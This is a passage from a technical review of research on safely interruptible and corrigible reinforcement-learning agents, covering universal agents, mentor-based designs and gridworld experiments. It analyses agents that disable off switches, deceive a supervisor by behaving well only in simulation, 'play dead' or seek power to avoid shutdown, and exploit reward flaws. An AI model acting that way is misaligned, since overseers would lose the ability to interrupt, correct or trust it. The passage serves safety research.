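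The rest of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose that following the final model stays costly, so that the average gap does not go to 0. Then, infinitely often, at least some fixed share of all steps so far must have been costly. By the separation lemma, each of these steps offers a run of τ actions that would refute the model, where τ = H(ε/2) is the same at every step. With |A| actions to choose from, the chance that the agent carries out this run at step k is at least

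(1/√k) · (1/log k)^τ · (1/|A|)^τ.

The factors are the chance that a burst starts, the chance that the agent ignores every override for τ steps, and the chance that it picks the right actions. The proof uses 1/√k for the first factor, which is about twice the algorithm's actual probability, but this does not affect whether the sum is infinite.

For large k, (log k)^τ is smaller than k^(1/4), so each term is at least a constant divided by k^(3/4). If a share ε of the first t steps is costly, the sum up to t is at least about a constant times ε·t^(1/4), which grows without limit. This remains true if the costly steps come in rare clusters. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the agent almost surely carries out a refuting run at some point and abandons a model that was assumed to be final. This contradiction completes the proof.

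### How long a refutation takes

Take two actions, an operator who tries to override every step, and a refuting run of three steps. With γ = 0.5, three steps are enough for any mistake that costs more than 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 2. At step one million, the proof's formula gives

(1/1,000) · (1/13.8)³ · (1/2)³ ≈ 4.7 in 100 million.

With the algorithm's exact rate for starting bursts, the chance is about 2.4 in 100 million. This chance keeps falling, but slowly enough that successful bursts recur forever if the opportunity for them keeps recurring.

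Bursts that open with the right three actions are rare. Even if every step offered the opportunity, the expected number of such bursts would reach one only after about 3 billion steps, or almost a century at one action per second. At step one million, the chance of a ten-step run is only about 2 in a billion billion.

A more patient agent has to wait far longer. With γ = 0.99, a mistake that loses a quarter of the maximum value can take 207 steps to refute. The bursts do not reach that length until about step 10⁹⁰.

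### Limits of the theorem

The argument about moving down the list requires a deterministic world, where a single unexpected observation permanently rules out a wrong model. In a random world, an unlikely observation only makes a model less plausible.

The agent is also uncomputable. No program can list exactly the computable environments or find the first one that fits a history. Lattimore and Hutter show that no deterministic program can be weakly optimal in all these worlds. For any such program, there is a computable world that simulates it and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent acts differently from the program. An agent that runs the program gets no reward there, though it could have had 1 at every step. They leave open whether a program with a random number generator could be weakly optimal in all these worlds, but think it unlikely.

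Smaller classes are more promising. Lattimore and Hutter note that a program with access to random numbers can run their agent if another program can list the class. Their example is the class of finite Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards. Orseau and Armstrong's proof needs only a list that contains the true world, so it should apply to such a class, including its worlds where mistakes are irreversible.

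The guarantee is an average in the limit, so it permits any behaviour for the first trillion steps. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, prove a stronger result for a finite class of deterministic environments, where their agent eventually acts optimally at every step. A bound for finite times is possible even in general environments if the agent has help. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, also use occasional bursts whose length grows with log t, but a trusted mentor chooses the actions in them. They prove that, apart from a number of steps that grows roughly as T^(2/3), their agent does about as well as its best mentor over the first T steps. They do not study whether it ignores interruptions.

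An agent that enters a trap it cannot escape counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better there. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as unavoidable for learners in such worlds.

### A counterexample to the worry about shutdown?

Orseau and Armstrong trace to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom the concern that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown would lower its expected reward. They present the theorem as a counterexample. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* counts the paper among the formal results that people use to argue that shutdown is not so difficult.

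The agent is a counterexample to the claim that great ability *by itself* leads to resistance. It can learn any world in a vast class, yet its plans give it nothing to gain from escaping an override. Its models predict what it will observe after each action, and a forced action enters the history like any other. When the agent plans, it assumes it will choose all its future actions, so it never counts a future override as a loss.

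But the concern is mostly about agents that maximise the reward they will actually receive, and Orseau and Armstrong's own two-state world supports the concern for those agents. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more broadly that no single reward function can make an agent that maximises its discounted sum meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria for corrigibility across a class of worlds in which the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its reward. The two results are compatible because, as Hudson observes, Orseau and Armstrong try to define a corrigible policy, not a corrigible reward function. Orseau and Armstrong's theorem shows that one unusual design avoids the problem, but not whether developers would choose that design or training would produce it.

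Orseau and Armstrong also write that their agent "will not try to prevent" the operator from overriding it, which is more than they prove. Early on, the first model that fits the history might be one in which all rewards stop when someone picks up the remote control. The agent would then keep people away from the remote until it had refuted that model, which could take billions of steps. Later, it could still disable the button by accident during a burst, or because the best plan for an uninterrupted future happens to break it.

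The theorem does not cover permanent shutdown, because it assumes an endless history in which the agent keeps observing and learning while somebody else chooses its actions. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, model death as the end of all observations, which for a reward maximiser is equivalent to a reward of 0 forever. They prove that an optimal agent that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain death if rewards are never negative and some other action is worth more than 0. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death. Orseau and Armstrong's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so if an off-switch ends the agent's history instead of replacing its actions, an agent that has learned this has a reason to avoid the switch.

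The theorem is therefore a valid counterexample to a sweeping claim, but it is weak evidence about any system someone might build. MIRI's *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) described the work more modestly, as a new approach to corrigibility.

### Policy search and the nightly pause

Policy search, which Orseau and Armstrong were unsure about, looks for policies that earn more total reward without learning the value of each action. In the two-state world, it would favour the policy that avoids the operator, because that policy earns more once θ reaches 0.5.

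Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that black-box methods such as evolution strategies, which use only the total reward, in general search for the policy that is best in the world with the overrides included. Policy-gradient methods, which make small adjustments to the probabilities of actions, are also not safely interruptible by default, but *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that a simple modification can sometimes fix the on-policy ones.

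The other open case is the *scheduled interruption*. An operator might stop the agent every night at 2 a.m. for an hour, or announce a pause in advance. The agent should not resist the pause, but it should prepare for it so that the pause disrupts its current task as little as possible. Orseau and Armstrong suspect this needs a completely different solution.

The override scheme can already describe a scheduled pause, because the initiation function can return 1 whenever the clock in the agent's observations shows a time between 2 and 3. The theorem then applies, but it guarantees the wrong behaviour. A warehouse robot that has learned to expect no interruptions will set out on a twenty-minute trip at 1:55 and be stopped outside in the rain with a box for an hour. A robot that plans for the pause would sort boxes inside until 2, but planning for the pause would also give it a reason to set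 the clock back.

Foresight might be harmless if the agent could not influence the schedule. It could then choose only how to spend the time before the pause, and the designers want it to choose well. But when an agent can learn any computable world, it is hard to guarantee that none of its actions affects the clock, the announcement or the person who makes it. Conrad and colleagues point out that work on safe interruptibility deals with interruptions during training and leaves out those after deployment, when a scheduled pause would be most common.

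## Random worlds, other learners and mistakes that cannot be undone

In a random world, Orseau and Armstrong's universal agent would soon discard the true model, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Agents for random worlds instead keep all their models and adjust their weights. This method is enough to learn a random world in the limit, but other learners and mistakes that cannot be undone are harder to handle.

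### Two agents for random worlds

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study Thompson sampling with weights updated by Bayes' rule in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. The agent draws a world, follows the best policy for that world for one *effective horizon*, which lasts until only a small share of the discounted reward remains, and then draws again.

The expected gap between the best achievable value and the agent's value provably tends to 0 if the agent starts from a countable list of worlds, such as all computable random ones, that includes the true world with a positive weight. The true world's weight never falls to 0, so the agent keeps drawing that world and learns what the best policy for it leads to. If a false world implies a higher value, the agent eventually draws it, tests this and lowers the world's weight.

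This is optimality *in mean*, which permits serious mistakes forever as long as their probability tends to 0. Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling keeps making them. In an example they developed with Armstrong, one action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Taking the other action twice in a row might one day lead to something better, though in the true world it never does. The agent keeps drawing worlds in which this has just started to work. After taking the other action once, it would do best to switch back, but it continues with the plan for the world it drew. With γ = 0.5, each such mistake lowers the agent's value by at least 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

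Inq, the strongly optimal agent of Cohen and colleagues, avoids this by exploring only as much as it expects to learn. For every length m, it finds the m-step *expedition* that it expects to change its beliefs most. It measures the change by the *information gain*, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its beliefs after and before the expedition. It takes the next step of the expedition with probability

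ρ = min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η · expected information gain},

where η is a constant. It decides afresh at every step whether to continue, so it completes the expedition with probability ρᵐ.

Inq's prior has finite entropy, so Inq can gain only a finite amount of information in its lifetime. Its chance of exploring therefore tends to 0, but only because it eventually has little left to learn from an expedition of any fixed length. By then it can predict the results of every plan over its horizon and choose the best one. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent can be strongly optimal without a bounded horizon.

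### Adding an operator

Neither paper considers interruptions, although Orseau co-wrote the one on Thompson sampling. Part of their reasoning extends easily to interruptions, because Bayes' rule weighs each world by how well it predicted an observation *given* the action, whether the agent or an operator chose that action. In this respect both agents resemble a table learner with a neutral learning rule.

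Exploration is the harder part. In Inq's proof, the finite supply of information implies that the sum of ρᵐ⁺¹ over time is finite, so ρ tends to 0. If an operator tries to override every step, Inq completes an expedition with a probability of only about (ρ(1 − θ))ᵐ, and the proof shows only that the sum of

(1 − θ)ᵐ · ρᵐ⁺¹

is finite. With the universal agent's schedule, 1 − θ = 1/log(t + 1), ρ could then climb back above a fixed level infinitely often. It could do so on at most a constant times (log T)ᵐ of the first T steps, which is a vanishing share.

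The proof of strong optimality therefore fails, but a version for average optimality still seems to work, and it would make Inq weakly safely interruptible in random worlds. A similar argument should work for Thompson sampling if its prior also has finite entropy. The agent has to follow its sampled plan for one horizon without an override, and the chance of that again shrinks only like a power of 1/log t. This is a proof sketch, and a complete proof would also have to cover how each agent behaves in the uninterrupted futures that the operator has so far kept it from entering.

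### Worlds that contain other learners

Both results assume that the true world is on the agent's list, so if that world contains other agents, the list has to include worlds that contain them. This is difficult because a Bayesian agent is usually more complex than anything it models. For example, a world that contains a second AIXI is not computable, so it is not on AIXI's list.

Game theorists call this the *grain of truth problem*. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of a repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives the others' actual strategies a positive probability. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the players' best replies to their beliefs about that class.

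Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate the difficulty with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one class of strategies, each strategy cooperates until some step t, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best reply is also in the class. If the class is expanded to include tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, some best replies lie outside it.

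Their solution uses a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" Programs can query the oracle too, even about themselves. This could create a paradox, since a program could query the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids this by answering at random when the probability is exactly p. If such a program queries the oracle about itself with p = 1/2, the oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is consistent with a random answer.

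The class of programs with access to such an oracle contains every computable policy and the Bayes-optimal policies for beliefs over the class. No program can compute the oracle exactly, but a program can produce guesses that converge to it. Leike and colleagues prove that if every agent is optimal in mean over this class, as Thompson sampling is, the probability that each agent plays within ε of a best reply tends to 1.

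Plain Bayesian agents can fail here if they do not know the game. In matching pennies, one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. With certain dogmatic priors, the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always plays heads. The second wins only a third of the time but never tries tails, because it expects disaster if it does. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, conceded in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper had not fully formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one.

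### What is missing for interrupted peers

A large enough class of models does not make an agent blind to its peers' interruptions. If a program can compute when an operator intervenes and what action the operator forces, then an interrupted peer is another policy in the class. A Thompson sampler in Bob's car would learn when Adam brakes, and so learn to tailgate. The convergence theorem makes the problem worse, because it guarantees a near-best reply to what the peers do, including when they are interrupted.

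Under a definition for this setting, each agent would have to approach a best reply to the others' base policies. Pruning suggests that an agent could do this by updating its weights only on steps without overrides. This works in a small world that every agent can see in full, because the state shows everything an override has changed.

In a general environment, an override can change things without the learner seeing it happen. Suppose an operator makes one robot unlock a door while a second robot is elsewhere. The second robot skips that step when it learns, as it should. Later, on a step without overrides, it finds the door open. It had correctly modelled the first robot as never unlocking doors, but that model fails to predict the open door and so loses weight. To avoid this error, the second robot would need to know what the override did, or model the override separately from the first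 robot. Even then, someone would have to prove that a group of such learners converges.

Newer theory may make interruption-blindness harder to achieve. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* predict their own actions as well as their observations, and treat their choices as evidence about similar agents. Two copies of such an agent can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because each expects the other to choose as it does. The framework guarantees that agents with a grain of truth converge to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its beliefs, including those about how its behaviour correlates with that of others.

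An override could mislead a self-predicting agent in two ways. If an operator forced one of two copies to defect, that copy might take its forced move as a sign that the other would defect too. An agent that learned to predict its own actions from a history full of overrides would also come to expect more of them. Orseau and Armstrong's agent is blind to interruptions because it assumes it will choose every future action itself. A self-predicting agent gives up that assumption, so to stay blind it would have to keep forced actions out of its model of itself.

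### Why an optimal agent must try everything

The remaining problem affects even a single agent that nobody interrupts. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that if an agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable world, then in a dangerous enough one it will end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

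The proof starts from the claim that a strongly optimal agent must try every computable plan of m steps infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If the agent tried such a plan only five times in such a situation, its history would also fit a second computable world, which is identical to the real one until the sixth attempt and gives the maximum reward forever afterwards. The agent would forgo this "heaven" every time the situation recurred, so it would not be optimal in the second world. To be optimal in both worlds, it has to make the sixth attempt and, by the same argument, the seventh, and so on forever.

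The argument assumes that the real world offers no heaven of its own, because an agent that already gets nearly the maximum reward has nothing better to look for. Suppose that each attempt at some plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, and that the agent keeps getting opportunities to try it. Its chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 1%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is 0. It can escape this only if the opportunities stop, which Cohen and colleagues call *incapacitation*. A real-world agent that no longer has any way to destroy itself has probably lost most of its other abilities too.

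The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, since destruction may remain possible on a share of steps that shrinks to zero. The argument also applies to Orseau and Armstrong's agent in deterministic worlds, because the imagined heaven can be deterministic too. To be safely interruptible in all these worlds, an agent must be asymptotically optimal when the operator does not interrupt, so every such agent faces the same danger.

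An operator offers only limited protection, because the agent has to ignore some overrides to learn. Suppose a robot with two actions stands at a cliff edge on every step, and an operator always tries to pull it back. On the universal agent's schedule, the robot would ignore the override and step forward at the start of a burst of exploration more than 40 times on average in the first million steps, and doing so once is enough to destroy it.

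Leike and colleagues had already noted that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case it leads to high reward. They show that Thompson sampling's total loss of reward grows more slowly than time only if the world is *recoverable*, meaning that an agent that switches to the best policy late can still regain most of the value. AIXI is not safely interruptible because it tends to stop exploring, but Cohen and colleagues call this tendency reasonable given their result.

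They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a trusted mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that the chance of handing over control tends to 0, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same situation. They tested an approximation of Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. The approximation earned more reward than the mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq and Thompson sampling, and it handed over control on about 7% of steps.

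### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen develop this idea into an agent, and give its rate of learning and a safety theorem. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior includes worlds with rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number chosen by the designer. Under this prior, after a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose, hence the name "Golden Handcuffs".

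The agent usually takes the action with the highest expected value under its current beliefs. At each step t, two things can hand control to a mentor:

- If the best value the agent can expect is −1 or less, a mentor acts for one step, and the agent then checks again.
- With probability t^(−1/3), the agent draws a mentor at random, and that mentor acts for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps.

The second rule provides the exploration. These *rollouts* have to grow longer because a mentor's policy may bring reward only after a while, and they become rarer so that the agent eventually acts for itself most of the time, though this can take long. With γ = 0.99, a rollout at step one million lasts 230 steps and a new one starts about 100 steps after the last one ends, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. At step 10¹² their share is about 4%.

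The capability theorem compares the agent's value at each step with the best mentor's value, starting from the same history. The sum of the squared shortfalls over the first T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3)·ln T. The number of steps on which the agent falls short by more than a fixed ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). Ebtekar and Cohen describe this as sublinear regret. Because each comparison starts from the agent's current situation, it does not count the value already lost to earlier mistakes. It also leaves out mentors that the agent draws with negligible probability.

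The safety theorem concerns unprecedented events. Let E be any event that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action, and let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. For some constant C, if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the agent's own planner never brings about E until a mentor has done so.

The reasoning is the trap argument with heaven replaced by hell. The prior includes a world that behaves like the real one until E happens and then gives a reward of −L forever. Until E happens, no evidence counts against this world, so it keeps a weight p that depends on how simple E is. The value of an action that triggers E is then at most 1 − (L + 1)·p. If p is one in a thousand and L is 1,999, this bound is −1. The planner acts only if some action is worth more than −1, and it then picks that action over one that triggers E. If a mentor triggers E anyway, the value falls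 to −1 or below, and the agent hands over control at once.

The protection weakens each time E happens. To keep the planner from causing the n-th occurrence, L has to be larger by a factor of n·log²(n + 1), where the logarithm is base 2. This factor is about 5 for the second occurrence and about 4,400 for the hundredth.

A more serious problem is that one theorem needs a large L and the capability theorem needs a small one. If it takes 100 bits to describe a catastrophe, L has to be at least 2¹⁰⁰, even before accounting for the unknown constant C. But the bound in the capability theorem grows with L², and for an L that large it guarantees nothing until after step 10¹⁸⁰. The agent might learn far faster than the bound suggests, but nobody has shown that it does. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments will have to show whether a useful balance exists. The agent is also uncomputable, and it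 cannot tell good new behavior from bad, so it may never do something useful that its mentors have never done.

### A planner that expects no mentors

The agent is interruption-blind in the sense that the algorithm's planner ignores future handovers. The planner assumes it will carry out its chosen policy forever and picks the one with the highest expected reward on that assumption, without taking either trigger into account. A mentor's actions go into the history like any others. Ebtekar and Cohen confirm that the agent usually optimises "as if it would never yield to a mentor".

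In the override scheme's terms, the mentors supply the interruption policy, the two triggers decide when to interrupt, and θ is always 1. Unlike Orseau and Armstrong's agent, this one never has to ignore an interruption to explore, because it learns from the overrides. Since it is blind to interruptions, it plans as if it will stay in control and may begin something that a rollout then spoils. The proof bounds this loss by a multiple of t^(−1/3), so the loss shrinks over time.

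An observer, however, would not see the agent as indifferent to losing control. It hands over control when it predicts that rewards could be very low, and it avoids low rewards anyway. It would therefore tend to avoid situations where mentors take over, though not because it would lose control.

Ebtekar and Cohen also object to blindness in general. An agent that plans as if its shutdown button does nothing may still learn that its operator expects the button to work and would scrap an agent that ignored it. The agent then has a reason to "play dead" when somebody presses the button, and perhaps to seek power so that it no longer has to. They expect their own design to be more robust because the trigger is internal and a mentor can take over if something unexpected goes wrong. They admit the design has no defence against an agent that builds a successor without the handcuffs. By the time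 a mentor takes over the original, it may be too late to stop the successor.

### Measuring against a mentor or against the best policy

Suppose the warehouse robot's mentor always stays inside and sorts boxes for 0.6 per step, while carrying boxes in from outside would earn 1. A robot that has to approach the best policy must go outside to find this out. It must also try everything else, including going down the stairs. If the robot only has to match its mentor, it may sort boxes forever. It can do better if its beliefs favour going outside, but no theorem guarantees that it will. It only needs to explore what its mentor does, so its exploration is as safe as the mentor's behaviour.

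Cohen and colleagues knew of no guarantee between these two that would require better than mentor-level performance without dooming the agent. Ebtekar and Cohen's theorems add a rate and a safety bound to the guarantee of mentor-level performance, but they do not provide an intermediate guarantee.

The Golden Handcuffs agent is therefore not safely interruptible in Orseau and Armstrong's sense, which requires the base policy to become optimal. It comes close to meeting a weaker version, which requires the base policy only to do as well as the best mentor. The capability theorem applies to the agent's performance with handovers to mentors included, but as handovers become rare, the planner alone should do nearly as well on most steps. Even this holds only when the mentors do the interrupting. Orseau and Armstrong's definition allows any interruption policy, and an outside operator who kept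 cutting the mentors' rollouts short would deprive the agent of the only exploration it is sure to get.

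## Learners whose actions are changed: gridworlds and language-model partners

The universal agents of the last two sections cannot run on any computer. Langlois and Everitt study algorithms that are used in practice, and ask what each one learns when somebody keeps changing its actions. They find that what an algorithm learns depends on which equation its values end up satisfying.

### The policy an agent holds and the policy it carries out

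A *modified-action Markov decision process* adds one function, P_A, to an ordinary Markov decision process. The agent holds a policy π, which Langlois and Everitt call its *virtual policy*. In state s, it carries out action a with probability P_A(a | π, s). These probabilities form the *empirical policy*, the behaviour an observer would see. If nobody changes the agent's actions, the two policies are the same.

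An interruption is the special case

P_A(a | π, s) = θ·I(s)·πᴵᴺᵀ(a | s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a | s),

which is the override scheme with a fixed θ and an initiation function that looks only at the current state. Orseau and Armstrong's scheme is more general in one way, since their I can depend on the whole history and their θ rises over time. The modified-action process is more general in another, because P_A can depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do in other states. A supervisor could run the policy in a simulator before letting the agent act, or inspect the activations of its neural network. P_A can also describe a damaged motor, or the errors that creep in when engineers compress a policy to fit cheap hardware.

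The process has only one agent. For Bob's car, Adam's braking would be part of how the world responds, not part of P_A, so the results below would not stop Bob's car from learning to tailgate.

### Which learners ignore the changes

Q-learning looks for values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the expected reward and E averages over the next state s′. P_A does not appear in this equation, so the solution is the same however anyone changes the agent's actions. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to it if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. This extends Orseau and Armstrong's result to changes that depend on the whole policy. But Langlois and Everitt assume the exploration, and they warn that an ε-greedy agent may not get it.

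Sarsa can be adapted to the new process in two ways. *Virtual Sarsa* values the next state using an action drawn from π, so it is the same as Safe Sarsa. It converges to the same values as Q-learning if its exploration also fades. *Empirical Sarsa*, the ordinary version, uses the action the agent actually carries out next. It accounts for changes at later steps but not at the current one, because each entry in its table gives the value of an action that the agent carries out.

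The equations for Empirical Sarsa may have no solution. Langlois and Everitt give a counterexample in their appendix. Action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again, with a discount of 0.9. A supervisor substitutes action 2 only if the policy picks action 3 with certainty. As long as the policy sometimes picks action 1 and otherwise picks action 3, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so the agent should always pick it. Once it does, action 3 is worth 1 − 0.9·2 = −0.8, so the agent should go back to action 1. If a solution does exist, Empirical Sarsa converges to it under the same conditions as Virtual Sarsa.

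*Evolution strategies*, which evaluate a policy only by its total reward, adapt to every change, although they can get stuck on a good but suboptimal policy.

An agent has two ways to avoid changes to its actions. It can steer the world towards states where changes are rarer, for instance by disabling an off switch, or it can alter its own policy so that the supervisor has no reason to step in. Langlois and Everitt call the motive for the first an *adversarial state incentive* and the motive for the second an *adversarial policy incentive*. A reward maximiser has both, Empirical Sarsa has only the first, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have neither.

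### A supervisor who simulates first

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a small world where the agent first chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. It gets its choice 90% of the time. In the simulation, completing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, with a penalty of 3.

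Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept catching them. Under the environment's rules, this policy earns −2.6 on average. Empirical Sarsa accounted for the forced abort and chose the simulation, which earns 0.6 on average. Working in reality without exploiting the flaw would have earned 1.8. Evolution strategies found the highest-earning policy, which behaves well in the simulation, exploits the flaw in reality, and earns 2.7. Each algorithm ended with the same policy in all 100 of its training runs, though evolution strategies needed orders of magnitude more data.

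Langlois and Everitt say the two lowest earners are arguably the best agents to have, because their behaviour shows the supervisor that the reward is flawed. This is a good argument for blindness during development, when somebody can still correct the reward. The argument is weaker after deployment, because the supervisor then has to catch the agent every time it tries to exploit the flaw.

Another experiment, in the appendix, shows that not every algorithm fits this scheme. Three actions give rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the more strongly the policy favours an action, the less likely the agent is to carry it out. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always picked the first action and averaged a reward of −0.46. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, split its choices between the first two actions and averaged −0.54,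 which is less than the learners that ignored the changes. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behaviour to future work. This gap in understanding matters because developers often train language models with methods derived from REINFORCE.

### The off-switch gridworld

Four years earlier, *AI Safety Gridworlds* described the first well-known experiment on neural networks and interruptions. An agent has at most 100 steps per episode to walk through a narrow corridor to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. When it enters a certain cell in the corridor, there is a 50% chance that an interruption holds it there until the episode ends. A button elsewhere in the room disables the interruption, but reaching it takes a detour.

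A reward maximiser should press the button. Suppose that the direct route takes ten steps and the detour adds four. Without the button, the agent earns about 40 in half of the episodes and −100 in the other half, for an average of −30. With the button, it earns about 36 every time. The researchers wanted an agent that leaves the button alone, so they also tracked a hidden safety score that counts only uninterrupted episodes. Pressing the button lowers that score by only 4 points on their plots.

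"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested two agents that were recent in 2017, training each for a million steps with a small network of two hidden layers. A2C, an on-policy agent, learned to press the button that disables interruptions. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. The researchers ran each agent 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, so the averages look steadier than the training was.

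Langlois and Everitt repeated the experiment with their four algorithms. In the original world, an interruption that has begun repeats on every later step, so whether the agent is interrupted depends on its history. They added a cell where the agent is always interrupted, so that its position determines whether it is interrupted. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not press the button, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did. Some runs of Virtual Sarsa alternated between the two routes. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate, which they had chosen because the algorithm was extremely slow to learn how bad a permanent interruption is when the rate shrank over time.

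In a second gridworld, blindness to changed actions hurts the agent. The agent can gain 5 points by drinking whisky on its way to a gold coin worth 50, but it then acts at random 90% of the time. A learner that ignores changes to its actions drinks the whisky because it plans as if it will still walk straight to the gold. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller version in which the random moves tend to lead away from the gold. The table combines results from their proofs and experiments.

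| Learner | Changes to its actions | What the proof covers | Simulation check | Off switch | Whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignores them | Convergence, given exploration | Exploits everywhere | Leaves it on | Drinks |
| Virtual Sarsa | Ignores them | Convergence, given exploration that fades | Exploits everywhere | Leaves it on | Drinks |
| Empirical Sarsa | Adapts to later ones only | Convergence, if a solution exists | Retreats to the simulation | Disables it | Abstains |
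| Evolution strategies | Adapts to all | The goal of the search, not convergence | Deceives the supervisor | Disables it | Abstains |

*AI Safety Gridworlds* explained the difference by whether a method is off-policy or on-policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy and still ignores the changes.

### Freezing an agent or overriding its action

Rainbow's result depended on a small change to its code. The agent chose to go left along the corridor, and the interruption mechanism replaced this with "up", which leads nowhere. The researchers had to make Rainbow learn from "up", the action it carried out, rather than "left", the action it had proposed.

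If Rainbow records "up", it learns that moving up in the corridor is useless, which is true with or without an operator. It learns about "left" only from the steps on which it actually moved left, so it still values the corridor highly. If it records "left" instead, it learns from the same events that moving left often fails in this cell. The button prevents these failures, so the agent has a reason to press it.

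Freezing an agent in place has the same effect as recording the wrong action. The agent chooses "left" but doesn't move, and its record shows no substitute action to explain why. So the interruption looks to the agent like a property of the corridor, as the rain did in the first version of the warehouse story. An onlooker may not be able to tell a frozen robot from an overridden one.

Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if it recorded the actions it chose before the drink changed them. A designer who could tell interruptions from self-inflicted damage could therefore record the executed action for interruptions and the chosen action for damage. This works only if the change depends on the policy's choice in the current state. It could not reproduce the effect of the supervisor who simulates first, because that supervisor's changes depend on what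 the policy does in other states.

Another common feature of deep learning agents also lets interruptions affect what they learn. Rainbow normally learns from *n-step returns*, which add up the real rewards of several steps before relying on the network's estimate. The researchers switched them off because, with three-step returns, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. In the two-state world from the first section, a two-step return for going to s₂ is 1 + 0.5·1 + 0.25·2 = 2 if the agent acts freely and 1 + 0.5·0 + 0.25·2 = 1.5 if the operator forces action b. Staying in s₁ for a step is worth 1.9. Starting from the correct values, the agent would therefore begin to favour staying once θ exceeded 0.2. An engineer who used Rainbow with all its usual features could not count on the indifference in the published result.

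Riedl and Harrison faced the same problem in their gridworld, where pressing the button lets a human drive the robot away from its goal. Their trained Q-learner earned 9,967 points in an undisturbed trial of 1,000 steps, but only 5,655 when interruptions began after training. In their design, the robot keeps learning in a simulation while a human moves its body. If its sensors switched straight back afterwards, the robot would suddenly be far from the goal, and its next update would lower the value of the last simulated state. To prevent this, a frozen copy of the agent drives the body back to a cell with the highest reward seen so far before the learner returns. The simulation and the drive back would be unnecessary if the learner could record the human's driving as its own actions.

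### Neural networks and replay

El Mhamdi and colleagues conjectured that a neural network may *overfit* (fit too closely) to the states that interruptions push the agents into. They suggested replaying steps more often if they come long after an interruption, but they did not test the conjecture or the remedy.

The off-switch gridworld is a fairly hard test of the conjecture. With a direct route of ten steps, an interrupted episode has about 95 steps in the frozen cell, while a successful episode ends after ten. An agent that ignores the button would therefore collect more than four-fifths of its data in that cell. Rainbow still learned to head for the goal. Its prioritised replay may have helped, because it favours steps that the network predicts badly, and steps in the frozen cell soon become easy to predict. But this was a single agent in a tiny world, so the result is weak evidence about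 several large networks that learn together.

A drawback of the proposal is that the network could learn least about the places where people intervene most often. If an operator always takes over near a cliff and keeps control for a while, nearly every observation made there follows a recent interruption, so replay would favour observations from elsewhere.

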